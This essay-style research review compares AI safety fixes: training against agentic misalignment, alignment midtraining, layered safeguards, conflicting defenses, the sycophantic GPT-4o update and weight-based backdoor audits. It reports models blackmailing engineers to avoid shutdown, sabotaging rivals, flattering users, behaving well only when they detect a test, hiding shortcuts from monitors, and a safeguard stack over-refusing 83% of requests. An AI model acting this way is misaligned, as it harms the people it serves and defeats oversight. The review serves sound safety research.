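*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) comes closest to comparing two safety fixes on a broader test after they tie on a first one. The researchers were trying to correct a fault in Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In 2025, Anthropic had reported experiments in which models from several companies worked as agents, acting through tools such as email instead of just answering questions. In fictional scenarios, some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic calls this behavior agentic misalignment.

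Kutasov and colleagues think that gaps in Claude 4's safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat without tools. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

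The main measure was the average rate of misbehavior on three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training on situations like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, collected responses, and kept about 10,000 in which the model resisted the temptation. Training on these 30 million tokens reduced the rate only to 15%, although every example showed the right behavior.

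They then generated new responses after adding instructions to the system prompt that encouraged the model to act openly, respect rules and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. The resulting responses avoided the wrong action and also discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on the best version reduced the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

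In the other data set, a person asks Claude for advice about an ethical dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude gives a careful answer, without using any tools or facing a temptation of its own. Just 3 million tokens of this advice also reduced misbehavior on the honeypots to about 1%.

The two data sets tied on the honeypots. But on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior, the model trained on the advice did better overall than the models trained on either the 30-million-token or the 85-million-token set of honeypots.

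Making the advice data took several steps. The researchers divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, into sections and generated a scenario for each. Claude drafted the user's request and revised it, then wrote a response with extra instructions in the system prompt. Finally, Claude reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. The researchers also tried leaving out each of the two revisions.

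| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, model also discusses the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without revised requests | not given | 2% |
| Advice, without rewritten responses | not given | 19% |

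Not revising the requests made little difference, as the change from 1% to 2% was within the margin of error, but not rewriting the responses undid nearly all of the benefit.

It is hard to say which of the tied fixes was simpler. The advice is simpler by description length, since at 17 bits a token it takes about 51 million bits to write out and the large honeypot set takes about 1.4 billion. But making the advice was more elaborate, with six steps and a long document. Both fixes leave the company with a single model that runs as fast as before. Someone who preferred less data would have chosen the advice, while someone who preferred fewer steps might have chosen the honeypots or dropped the rewriting.

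The comparison can't show that the advice data worked better because there was less of it, since the two data sets also differ in subject and in how Claude wrote the responses. Kutasov and colleagues emphasize two other explanations: the advice explains why some actions are better than others, and it is less similar to the test. A model can hardly succeed on the honeypots by memorizing advice about other people's dilemmas.

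Anthropic's released models fit this account, though they differ from one another in many ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on artificial honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on honeypots. Training on something close to the test can also hide a problem, because the score improves more than the model's behavior does.

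### An extra stage of training

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training the model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, before the usual post-training. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding more varied environments to the reinforcement learning also helped, even when the added tools weren't useful for the task. The improvements added up, so in these experiments using more interventions worked better than using fewer.

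Li, Wichers and colleagues studied the extra stage more closely in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). A model spec, like Claude's constitution, is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Midtraining takes place between a model's initial training and its post-training. Their version trains the model on many artificial documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

Their toy example shows how such documents can determine which values a model learns from later data that fit several explanations. The later data were conversations that express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences might reflect valuing affordable things, valuing American things, or just liking cream cheese. They first trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by a fondness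 for America. After both copies trained on the same cheese conversations, the first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transportation, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

In a test of agentic misalignment, midtraining followed by training on spec-following conversations reduced the rate of misbehavior from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, without midtraining, reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively. The test involved tools and a threat of replacement, and none of the training conversations included either.

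Midtraining adds a stage and 41 million tokens of documents, but with it the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer training conversations to reach similar performance, depending on the model and on whether the conversations included reasoning. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero misbehavior without midtraining. The two procedures were then tied, and the test was too easy to show whether one was better.

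Li and colleagues also varied the spec. One version gave five rules without explanation. A second explained the values behind each rule, and a third, equally long, broke the rules down into more detailed ones. With the same amount of training data, both longer versions led to less misbehavior under new conditions than the short one. With the short version, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. The detailed rules reduced this to 12% and the explanations to 2%, so the kind of detail mattered for at least this type of failure.

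Other researchers have had less success with midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the cheese experiment on six models. Documents praising America could make a model more pro-American even without the conversations about cheese, so they looked for an effect that appeared only when the documents and conversations were combined. They found it clearly in six of twelve cases and marginally in one more. They did reproduce the large reduction in agentic misalignment. In their own runs with Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of misbehavior was 6% with midtraining and 44% without it.

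Even a little contradictory data undid much of the improvement. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the training conversations with ones that contradicted the spec, misbehavior rose to 31% with midtraining, compared with 65% without it. When they replaced 20%, misbehavior with midtraining reached 67%, the model's rate before either kind of training. Midtraining still helped at every level they tried.

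The same researchers built a new test around an AI clerk that assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk can follow a charter of fairness rules or choose the cheapest crew. Their largest model, with about 110 billion weights, read 190 million tokens about the charter and then saw 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favor the cheapest crew, the resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, the two versions knew the charter equally well and were about equally likely to endorse it, so a test based on conversation would have scored them as equal.

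Baines and colleagues then showed the model perfect examples of five of the charter's seven rules, to see whether midtraining would carry over to the other two. It carried over only partly, with the model following the two missing rules 53% of the time with midtraining and 19% without it. In a smaller model, midtraining raised the figure from 26% to 37%. The effect weakened further when the documents described those two rules in general terms instead of giving worked examples.

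OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, also found that the effects faded as tests became less like the training documents. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs that choose the right action, and another copy on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions close to those documents. On more realistic tests of chat and tool use, the two copies were hard to tell apart, and the second sometimes behaved better.

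Differences in the documents and in the training that followed might explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI's documents described fictional scenarios instead of explaining a spec, and its later training covered math, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. Anthropic followed its documents with training on safe behavior. That kind of training may produce much of the improvement by itself. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved OpenAI models' behavior well outside the subjects used for training, and that the gains held up under adversarial pressure.

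### Prompts against steering

So far, the more elaborate procedures have often done better. The best-known evidence for simpler ones is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It compared simple prompts with training and several kinds of steering as ways to make Google's Gemma-2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated instructions. One language model wrote a prompt for each concept. Another rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and a combined score penalized answers that failed at any of the three.

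Prompting had the highest average score, at 0.89. LoRA adapters scored 0.62, and steering vectors made by subtracting average activations scored 0.24. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, the most elaborate of the four methods, scored lowest, at 0.17.

One comparison in these results resembles the choice between fixes A and B. On the Gemma model with two billion weights, prompting and LoReFT, a method that trains a small edit to the activations, both scored 0.71. On the model with nine billion weights, prompting scored 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. Prompting, the simpler method, did better on the larger model, probably because larger models are better at following instructions. The same instruction in fix A might therefore work better when the company upgrades its assistant.

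Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders. Steering with an autoencoder requires knowing which concept each feature represents, and AxBench relied on labels generated by a language model. They instead matched features to the tags people had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With this extra work, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score, and matched it for several forums. Prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train these models to respond to prompts, which makes prompting hard to beat.

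Neither study involved safety or users who push back, so they provide only indirect evidence about fix A. They do show that a method's ranking can depend on how carefully someone sets it up. If a developer compares a carefully worded instruction with a hastily built pipeline, the result will reflect the difference in effort more than the difference in simplicity.

### Tests that models recognize

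Real use is a new situation for a model that can distinguish it from a test. Two fixes could then perform equally well on tests even if one of them makes the model behave well only when it detects signs of a test. OpenAI raised this possibility about midtraining on safety documents, which might make a model better at recognizing tests without improving its behavior elsewhere.

A fix can also teach a model to hide the behavior a developer is looking for. If training penalizes a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may learn to take them without mentioning them. This penalty is a very simple fix, and it would seem successful to anyone who checked only the model's reasoning. Monitoring the model in use may not expose the problem either. Tests before release indicate that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening, according to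 the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### What predicted success

Interventions that nearly tied in these studies performed differently in new situations. The advice data beat the honeypots; it was a smaller dataset but took an elaborate method to produce. Prompting beat LoReFT and was simpler in almost every sense. Mixing in ordinary examples was safer than the "evil" vector, but it isn't clear which is simpler. To pick the better fix each time by choosing the simpler one, a developer would have needed the right measure of simplicity for each case, and could have identified that measure only after seeing the results.

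How precisely a fix conveyed the intended behavior was a better guide than its simplicity. Rewriting the advice to match the constitution made it clearer what Claude should do and why. Explaining the reasons behind a rule made the rule harder to misuse, and concept ablation removed a wrong interpretation directly. But the charter lost its influence when 164 examples suggested another motive. This pattern is a hypothesis based on a few studies, most of them by the people who invented the methods being tested. Precision is also harder to judge than length, because nobody can count in advance how many wrong interpretations a fix leaves open.

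The company can still check which situations each fix doesn't cover. Fix A may tell the assistant to stand firm without telling it what to do when a user brings good evidence. Fix B's adapter may have learned only from examples in which the user was wrong. A longer instruction for Fix A or more varied examples for Fix B might make the fix both more robust and more complicated.

Differences under new conditions are also often large enough for a small test to detect. Shapira and colleagues compared the thirty-word instruction with the zeroed weights, and the two were 24 percentage points apart when users argued their point. With 200 such conversations per fix, the company could measure a gap of that size to within about nine points.

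## Whether more components make a fix brittle

Most of the extra steps that helped in those training experiments ended when the training did, leaving a single model with no added parts that could fail. Fix B's adapter and classifier, however, run in every conversation, and its rewriting step runs whenever the classifier flags a reply. An extra part can make a system more or less reliable, depending on what happens when that part fails. It adds another way for the system to fail, as engineers often say, but it can also serve as a backup, as an airliner's second engine does.

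### When every part must work, and when one is enough

Suppose a fix has five parts and works only if all five do, which engineers call a series arrangement. Each part works 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure doesn't change the chance of another's, the chance that all five work is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 95.1%. The fix therefore fails nearly five times as often as any single part.

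In a parallel arrangement, one working part is enough. Suppose two filters check every reply, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. A bad reply reaches the user only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

But filters often miss the same replies. If the filters miss bad replies with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the correlation between their misses is

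ρ = [P(both miss) − *p*₁*p*₂] / √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Rearranging this gives

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of bad replies. If their misses are independent, 1% of bad replies get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 5.5% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). The second filter then catches 45% of the bad replies that get past the first, instead of 90%. With a correlation of 1, it catches none of them.

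Correlated failures make a series arrangement more reliable. If the five parts always failed at the same moments, the fix would work 99% of the time, and if their failures never overlapped, it would work 95% of the time. An engineer who wrongly assumes independence therefore can't be far off in the series case, but the same mistake in the parallel case can make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

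Two filters can work in parallel against bad replies, since either one can block them, but in series for good replies, since both must let them through. If each filter wrongly blocks 2% of good replies and their errors are independent, together they block almost 4%.

### What happens when part of fix B fails

Fix B uses both arrangements. Suppose that with the adapter alone, the assistant's drafts give in during 100 of the 1,000 test conversations instead of 300. The classifier flags 75 of those drafts, and the rewriting step repairs 60 of the 75. That leaves the 40 failures the company measured: 25 drafts that the classifier missed and 15 that the rewriting step failed to repair. The classifier and the rewriting step are in series, since neither achieves anything without the other. Together they are in parallel with the adapter. The failure rate is

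0.10 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.80) = 0.04

An engineer who had tested the classifier only on the unmodified assistant might have predicted fewer failures. If the classifier catches 90% of that assistant's bad drafts, using 0.90 in the formula instead of 0.75 gives 28 failures. The real pipeline has more because the adapter has already handled the easy conversations, and the remaining bad drafts are harder to recognize.

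The table shows what would happen if part of either fix stopped working, for example because of a faulty software update. It assumes that the software sends the original draft if the rewriting step crashes.

| What stops working | Failures in 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 |
| Fix B's classifier or its rewriting step | 100 |
| Fix B's adapter | 84 |
| Fix B's adapter and classifier | 300 |
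| Fix A's instruction | 300 |

Fix B has three parts that can break, but losing any one of them does much less damage than losing fix A's only part, its instruction. If each part stopped working on one day in a hundred, fix A would average about 42.6 failures per thousand conversations and fix B about 41.6. In this example, the fix with more components is slightly less brittle.

When the company predicts results on familiar conversations, it also shouldn't mark fix B down for having three parts. The 4% score already includes every failure the parts had in the test, however correlated those failures were. The number of parts matters when something breaks or conditions change.

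A change in conditions could weaken the adapter and the classifier together, especially if the engineer trained both on the same examples. Suppose users start pasting in invented studies, the model drafts a reply that gives in to the user in 250 of 1,000 conversations, and the classifier flags only 30% of those drafts. If the rewriting step still repairs 80% of the flagged drafts, 190 failures remain. A classifier can lose that much accuracy, since the detector that Shapira and colleagues trained did no better than chance when users pushed back in an unfamiliar way.

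### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have studied this problem for decades. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the majority decides the output. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models have made code easy to produce.

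*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

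Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Programs from different universities also failed together, so shared teaching does not explain the pattern. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

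Extra programs can still make failure much less likely, even when their failures are not independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used the same data to calculate how often a vote among three programs would fail, averaged over every possible trio. The vote failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have implied a roughly 600-fold improvement.

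Littlewood and colleagues asked whether to spend a budget on several ordinary versions or one very good one, a question close to the company's. Hatton had argued in 1997 that several versions were the better investment and that their advantage would grow as the individual programs improved. In Knight and Leveson's data, the advantage did tend to grow. In a second experiment, with 20 programs running under six sets of conditions, voting reduced failures by a factor of about 2 to 64, but the advantage tended to shrink as the programs became more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to predict which pattern a new project will follow.

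The case for layering AI safeguards has the same weak point. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways they can fail, points out that combining techniques with identical weaknesses would add no protection. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that the layers in a stack of seven AI safeguards did not fail independently. The stack also wrongly refused requests at a rate of 83%, compared with the 60% they had estimated by testing each safeguard separately.

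Knight and Leveson recommended deliberately looking for shared weaknesses, as hardware designers do, instead of hoping that separate work will produce different mistakes. For fix B, the engineer could train the classifier on bad drafts that the adapter failed to prevent. The classifier might then do worse on the unmodified assistant's drafts but better on the ones it has to catch.

### Fixes that weaken one another

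The series and parallel formulas can account for correlated failures, but adding a part can also damage an existing one. This is a particular danger when both parts change the same model's weights.

*Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such damage in six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with roughly one to eight billion weights. The study used six training or editing methods, two for each of three risks. For safety, DPO trains a model to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones, and CAT trains it to stay safe when its inputs are distorted. For privacy, NPO makes a model less likely to repeat chosen facts, and RMU scrambles its activations when those facts come up. For fairness, Unbias trains away stereotyped associations, and TV edits the weights to counteract a change linked to bias.

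The researchers first taught every model facts about invented authors, so that the privacy methods had something to remove. They then applied two defenses in sequence, always against different risks. Each of the six defenses can come first, with four possible defenses after it, which makes 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 in all. For each pair, they calculated how much of the earlier defense's gain the later one reversed:

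share reversed = (risk after both − risk after the earlier one) / (initial risk − risk after the earlier one)

For example, DPO reduced the rate at which Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful replies to 404 dangerous prompts from about 65% to 46.7%. Adding NPO raised the rate to 51.0%, which reversed 23% of the improvement.

Meng and colleagues call a pair of defenses a conflict if the later defense reduces the risk it targets but increases the risk the earlier one had reduced. They found conflicts in 57 of the 144 pairs, or 40%.

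| What the earlier defense protects | Pairs | Conflicts | Conflicts that reversed more than a tenth of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 48 | 30 | 20 |
| Safety | 48 | 18 | 10 |
| Privacy | 48 | 9 | 1 |

Many of the conflicts were small, and in 81 pairs the later defense reduced the earlier risk even further. CAT caused the most consistent problem. In all twelve cases where it followed a fairness defense, it reversed part of the earlier gain, by 19% to 72%.

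The order of the defenses also matters. On Llama-3.2-1B, adding RMU after DPO reversed 31% of the safety gain. When the researchers applied DPO after RMU, the privacy protection improved slightly. Results did not carry over reliably between models. NPO reversed 70% of DPO's safety gain on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but on the 7-billion-parameter model it cut harmful replies further, from 26.7% to 14.4%.

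The researchers trained each combination only once. Retraining with a different random seed might turn some conflicts into improvements or the reverse, so the 40% figure describes these runs and is not an estimate of how often developers should expect conflicts.

To find out why conflicts happen, they examined eleven cases. In each, they identified directions in the model's activations associated with the risk that the earlier defense had reduced, and checked whether the later defense pushed activations back along them. It did so in all eight cases where the earlier protection weakened and in none of the other three. Their remedy penalizes these backward shifts while the later defense is training. In tests on six conflicts, the penalty eliminated the loss of earlier protection, and the later defense kept at least about 97% of its benefit. Those six came from the cases they had already analyzed,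 so the tests don't show whether the remedy works on new ones. The remedy also makes the later defense more complicated, because a developer has to find the relevant directions and store measurements from the earlier models.

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, had already found similar interference across 417 combinations of three kinds of change: correcting facts in a model, making it forget dangerous knowledge, and compressing it so that it needs fewer computing resources. Compression often damaged the other two. Order mattered here as well. With one pair of methods, the score for successful corrections differed by 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on whether the researchers corrected or compressed the model first. General exam scores were the same in either order, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the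 difference. Some combinations worked well, though. Combining RMU, a forgetting method, with each of three methods of correcting facts gave nearly the same results in either order.

A single defense can cause similar damage. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 models, each with one defense, and measured risks that the defense did not target. Of 166 comparisons, 128 showed a statistically significant change, 83 for the worse and 45 for the better. In four of the harmful cases, the researchers also trained the original model on math problems for a similar amount of training, without the defense. The risk then rose less or fell, which suggests that the extra training was not the whole cause.

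Some of this damage was easy to miss. One safety defense didn't change how a model handled direct requests for private information. But in a tougher test, attempts to extract email addresses the model had memorized succeeded 60% more often than they did with the original model.

The company can learn more from these results about repeated training than about the number of components. Only fix B's adapter adds trained weights to the assistant. Fix B's classifier is a separate model and its rewriting step is an instruction, so neither can overwrite what the adapter learned. If the company later trained the assistant again to correct some other fault, that training could weaken the adapter, but it could also change how well the assistant follows fix A.

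### Four defenses stacked together

Stacking defenses doesn't always do visible harm. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measures how four defenses against planted false memories affect the everyday performance of an AI agent that stores memories of past conversations. One defense searches each message for eight suspicious text patterns, another blocks messages that didn't come from the user, and a third uses a language model to check whether each message looks suspicious. The fourth, a reranker, uses a language model to decide whether to trust each stored memory before the agent uses it.

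The agent read 750 messages from five long, harmless conversations and answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran every version three times. None of the four defenses detectably lowered accuracy, either alone or stacked together, although a drop of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. The full stack used 4.5% more tokens, which is the sum of the increases from the two defenses that call a language model when each is used alone.

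With all four defenses, accuracy was 4.7 points higher than with none. Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit, because blocking even one message changes the memories the agent forms afterward. Random variation was also large. In one conversation, a defense that never blocked anything appeared to raise accuracy by nine points.

The study is only partial evidence that stacking is harmless. Two of the four defenses never blocked a message, so the test mostly measured the other two. It also included no attacks, so it can't show whether the stack gives better protection than a single defense.

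Accuracy also didn't reflect some of the reranker's mistakes. When used alone, the reranker withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions. A review of 50 withheld memories found good reason to distrust only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but the agent switched from a correct answer without the reranker to a wrong one with it in only three of those cases.

Stacking the defenses also broke one of them at first. Each defense wrapped the next, but the reranker needed direct access to the stored memories, so it raised an error on every question. Bhowmik fixed this before the reported runs. The error made this failure obvious. In an earlier version of the code, however, a defense could stop working without anyone noticing, because the software recorded the message as harmless or the memory as trustworthy if a call to the language model kept failing.

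A different mistake in the earlier version distorted the results. Bhowmik had reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but those runs used a different language model from the runs without defenses, and the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points. All of these faults came from the connections between programs and from the test setup, not from the ideas behind the defenses. Much less can go wrong in those areas with fix A.

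### Good changes that made a bad update

The changes in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, a general product update rather than a safety fix, may have been harmless separately but harmful together. OpenAI says it often tests many small training changes independently, combines them into one model, and then evaluates that model before release.

This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably encouraged flattery because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse in some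 cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

Two additions to a reward can each look harmless when tested alone but do harm together. In a made-up example, the main reward signal scores an honest reply at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while two new signals each score the honest reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. If one new signal makes up 20% of the total reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the honest reply still scores higher, 0.66 to 0.58. If both new signals make up 20% each, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.62.

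OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI's first quick fix was to rewrite the system prompt. The company replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with instructions to "engage warmly yet honestly" and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", according to text that a hacker extracted and Fortune (2025) published. An OpenAI employee quoted by Willison said the original prompt had caused unintended effects and called the new one an "antidote".

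The company's later explanation focused on the reward signals used in training. These had affected the model's weights, and a new prompt could not undo that. The full rollback replaced the weights, and OpenAI could do it before working out which change had caused the problem. But it also removed whatever was good about the update. After the rollback, the company was still testing new fixes and revising its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted for more, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

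### Testing combinations

Each independent change doubles the number of combinations a developer could test. Ten changes that can each be on or off give 1,024 possible models, and many more if the changes are successive rounds of training, because their order can also vary. A developer who tests the ten changes one at a time covers only ten of those models.

Fix B is small enough to test thoroughly. Its three parts make eight combinations, but only four behave differently, because the classifier and the rewriting step do nothing without each other. The company already has results for the unmodified assistant and the full pipeline, so it only needs to test the adapter alone and the classifier and rewriting step without the adapter. Repeating all four tests on conversations in which users cite invented studies would show whether the adapter and the classifier still compensate for each other's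 failures there or fail together.

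## Whether small edits are easier to audit

The company could also audit its fixes, which means examining each fix and its effects inside the model instead of relying on test scores. Engineers often assume that a smaller fix is easier to audit, an idea with a long history in computer security.

### Economy of mechanism

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as small and simple as possible. They argued that normal use doesn't reveal security flaws, because ordinary users don't try to get access they shouldn't have. Somebody therefore has to inspect the software line by line, which works only if the design is small.

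In neural networks, as in ordinary software, normal use can fail to reveal serious flaws, such as a backdoor whose trigger nobody types. A programmer can usually work out what a line of code does by following the rest of the program, but nobody can reliably do this with a model's weights, because the effect of each weight depends on the prompt and on billions of other weights.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the whole protection mechanism to be small. Fix A's mechanism includes the model's weights, so an auditor who has read only the instruction has examined almost none of the mechanism.

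### Four things an auditor may want to do

An auditor may want to read an edit, trace a behavior to it, test its effects thoroughly or undo it. The table gives rough ratings for five kinds of fix, assuming the developer has kept the original model.

| Fix | Read it | Trace a behavior to it | Test its effects | Undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Easy | Easy for the whole text, harder for one phrase | Hard | Easy |
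| Steering vector | Partly, with tools | Easy for the whole vector, harder for its parts | Hard | Easy |
| Rank-1 adapter | Partly, with tools | Easy for the whole adapter, harder for its parts | Hard | Easy |
| Full fine-tune | Partly, with tools | Easy for the whole change, very hard for its parts | Hard | Easy, but all or nothing |
| Multi-part pipeline | Depends on the part | Often possible for each part, with good logs | Hard, but easier for parts that rarely act | Easy, one part at a time |

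With any of these fixes, a developer can run the model with and without the fix to see whether it causes a behavior. Even a small fix is hard to test thoroughly because users can send any prompt.

### Reading the edit

A person can read an instruction in seconds but has to run the model to learn how much the instruction changes its behavior. According to Anthropic's guide to prompting Claude Fable 5.2, quoted in Willison (2026), adding one sentence to the prompt for small coding tasks raised the share of runs in which the model consolidated duplicated code from under 10% to about 75%.

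Trained edits are harder to read, even when they are small. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) describes a rank-1 adapter trained to improve the reasoning of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but it achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. It made 448 small corrections across the model's layers, each controlled by a single number that varied from token to token.

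Ward and colleagues used a language model to look for what the texts that produced the largest values of each number in the adapter's activity had in common. This gave a single clear meaning for only 22% of the numbers, about the same share as for the model's ordinary neurons. A sparse autoencoder separated the adapter's activity into roughly 2,000 features, 62% of which had a clear meaning. They also steered the model with the adapter's directions to test whether the directions had the effects their meanings suggested, but the results were inconclusive.

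*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested the same kind of audit on small and large edits. In the scenario, a team receives a fine-tuned model and a short description of what the fine-tuning should have changed. A script turns the difference in weights into a one-page list of the tokens it affects most. A language model then checks the page for security-relevant changes that the description doesn't cover.

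In the main test, a secret phrase made a small Gemma model write code that sent web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of the correct one ending in "test". A row on the page would reveal this if it showed that the update made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". Bulut also tried an alternative that needed little compute, which ran both models on six example tasks and listed the tokens the update made more likely.

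| Edit containing the backdoor | Models | Caught from the weights | Caught from the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | 47 | 40 | 46 |
| LoRA adapter | 48 | 0 | 41 |

In this experiment, the larger edits were easier to read. The reviewer wrongly flagged only 7 of 320 clean full fine-tunes, but it did not do significantly better than a short script that applied a few rules to the same page. The reviewer never caught a backdoor that changed a single character of the address.

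Bulut designed the page for full fine-tunes, so another method might work better on adapters. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) classified what adapters do from their weights alone. They first had to remove an ambiguity, because the same edit can be written in infinitely many ways. For example, doubling a rank-1 adapter's column of numbers while halving its row leaves the edit unchanged.

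In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), Goel, Kim and colleagues instead trained models to describe their own edits. They made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which caused a model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when a message began with a secret code. They used all but 100 for training. On those 100, Qwen3-4B's descriptions of the hidden topic scored 4.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on its answers to 20 ordinary questions.

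The method also worked on higher-rank adapters and, less consistently, on full fine-tunes. But when Goel and colleagues trained five models to report the secret code instead of the topic, none got any of the 100 codes right. An auditor might therefore learn that a model's hidden topic is basketball without learning what triggers it. A model trained to report hidden topics was also almost useless for summarizing news stories it had learned from an adapter.

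### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) looked for such changes in 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens. They translated these differences into words and used them as steering vectors.

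For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered the model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

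These traces seem to arise because the training data are so uniform. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of them, although it sometimes also made the model learn the intended lesson less well. An adapter trained on varied examples may therefore leave few traces, even if it is small. A developer who trained the traces away could lose a way to detect a problem without fixing the problem itself.

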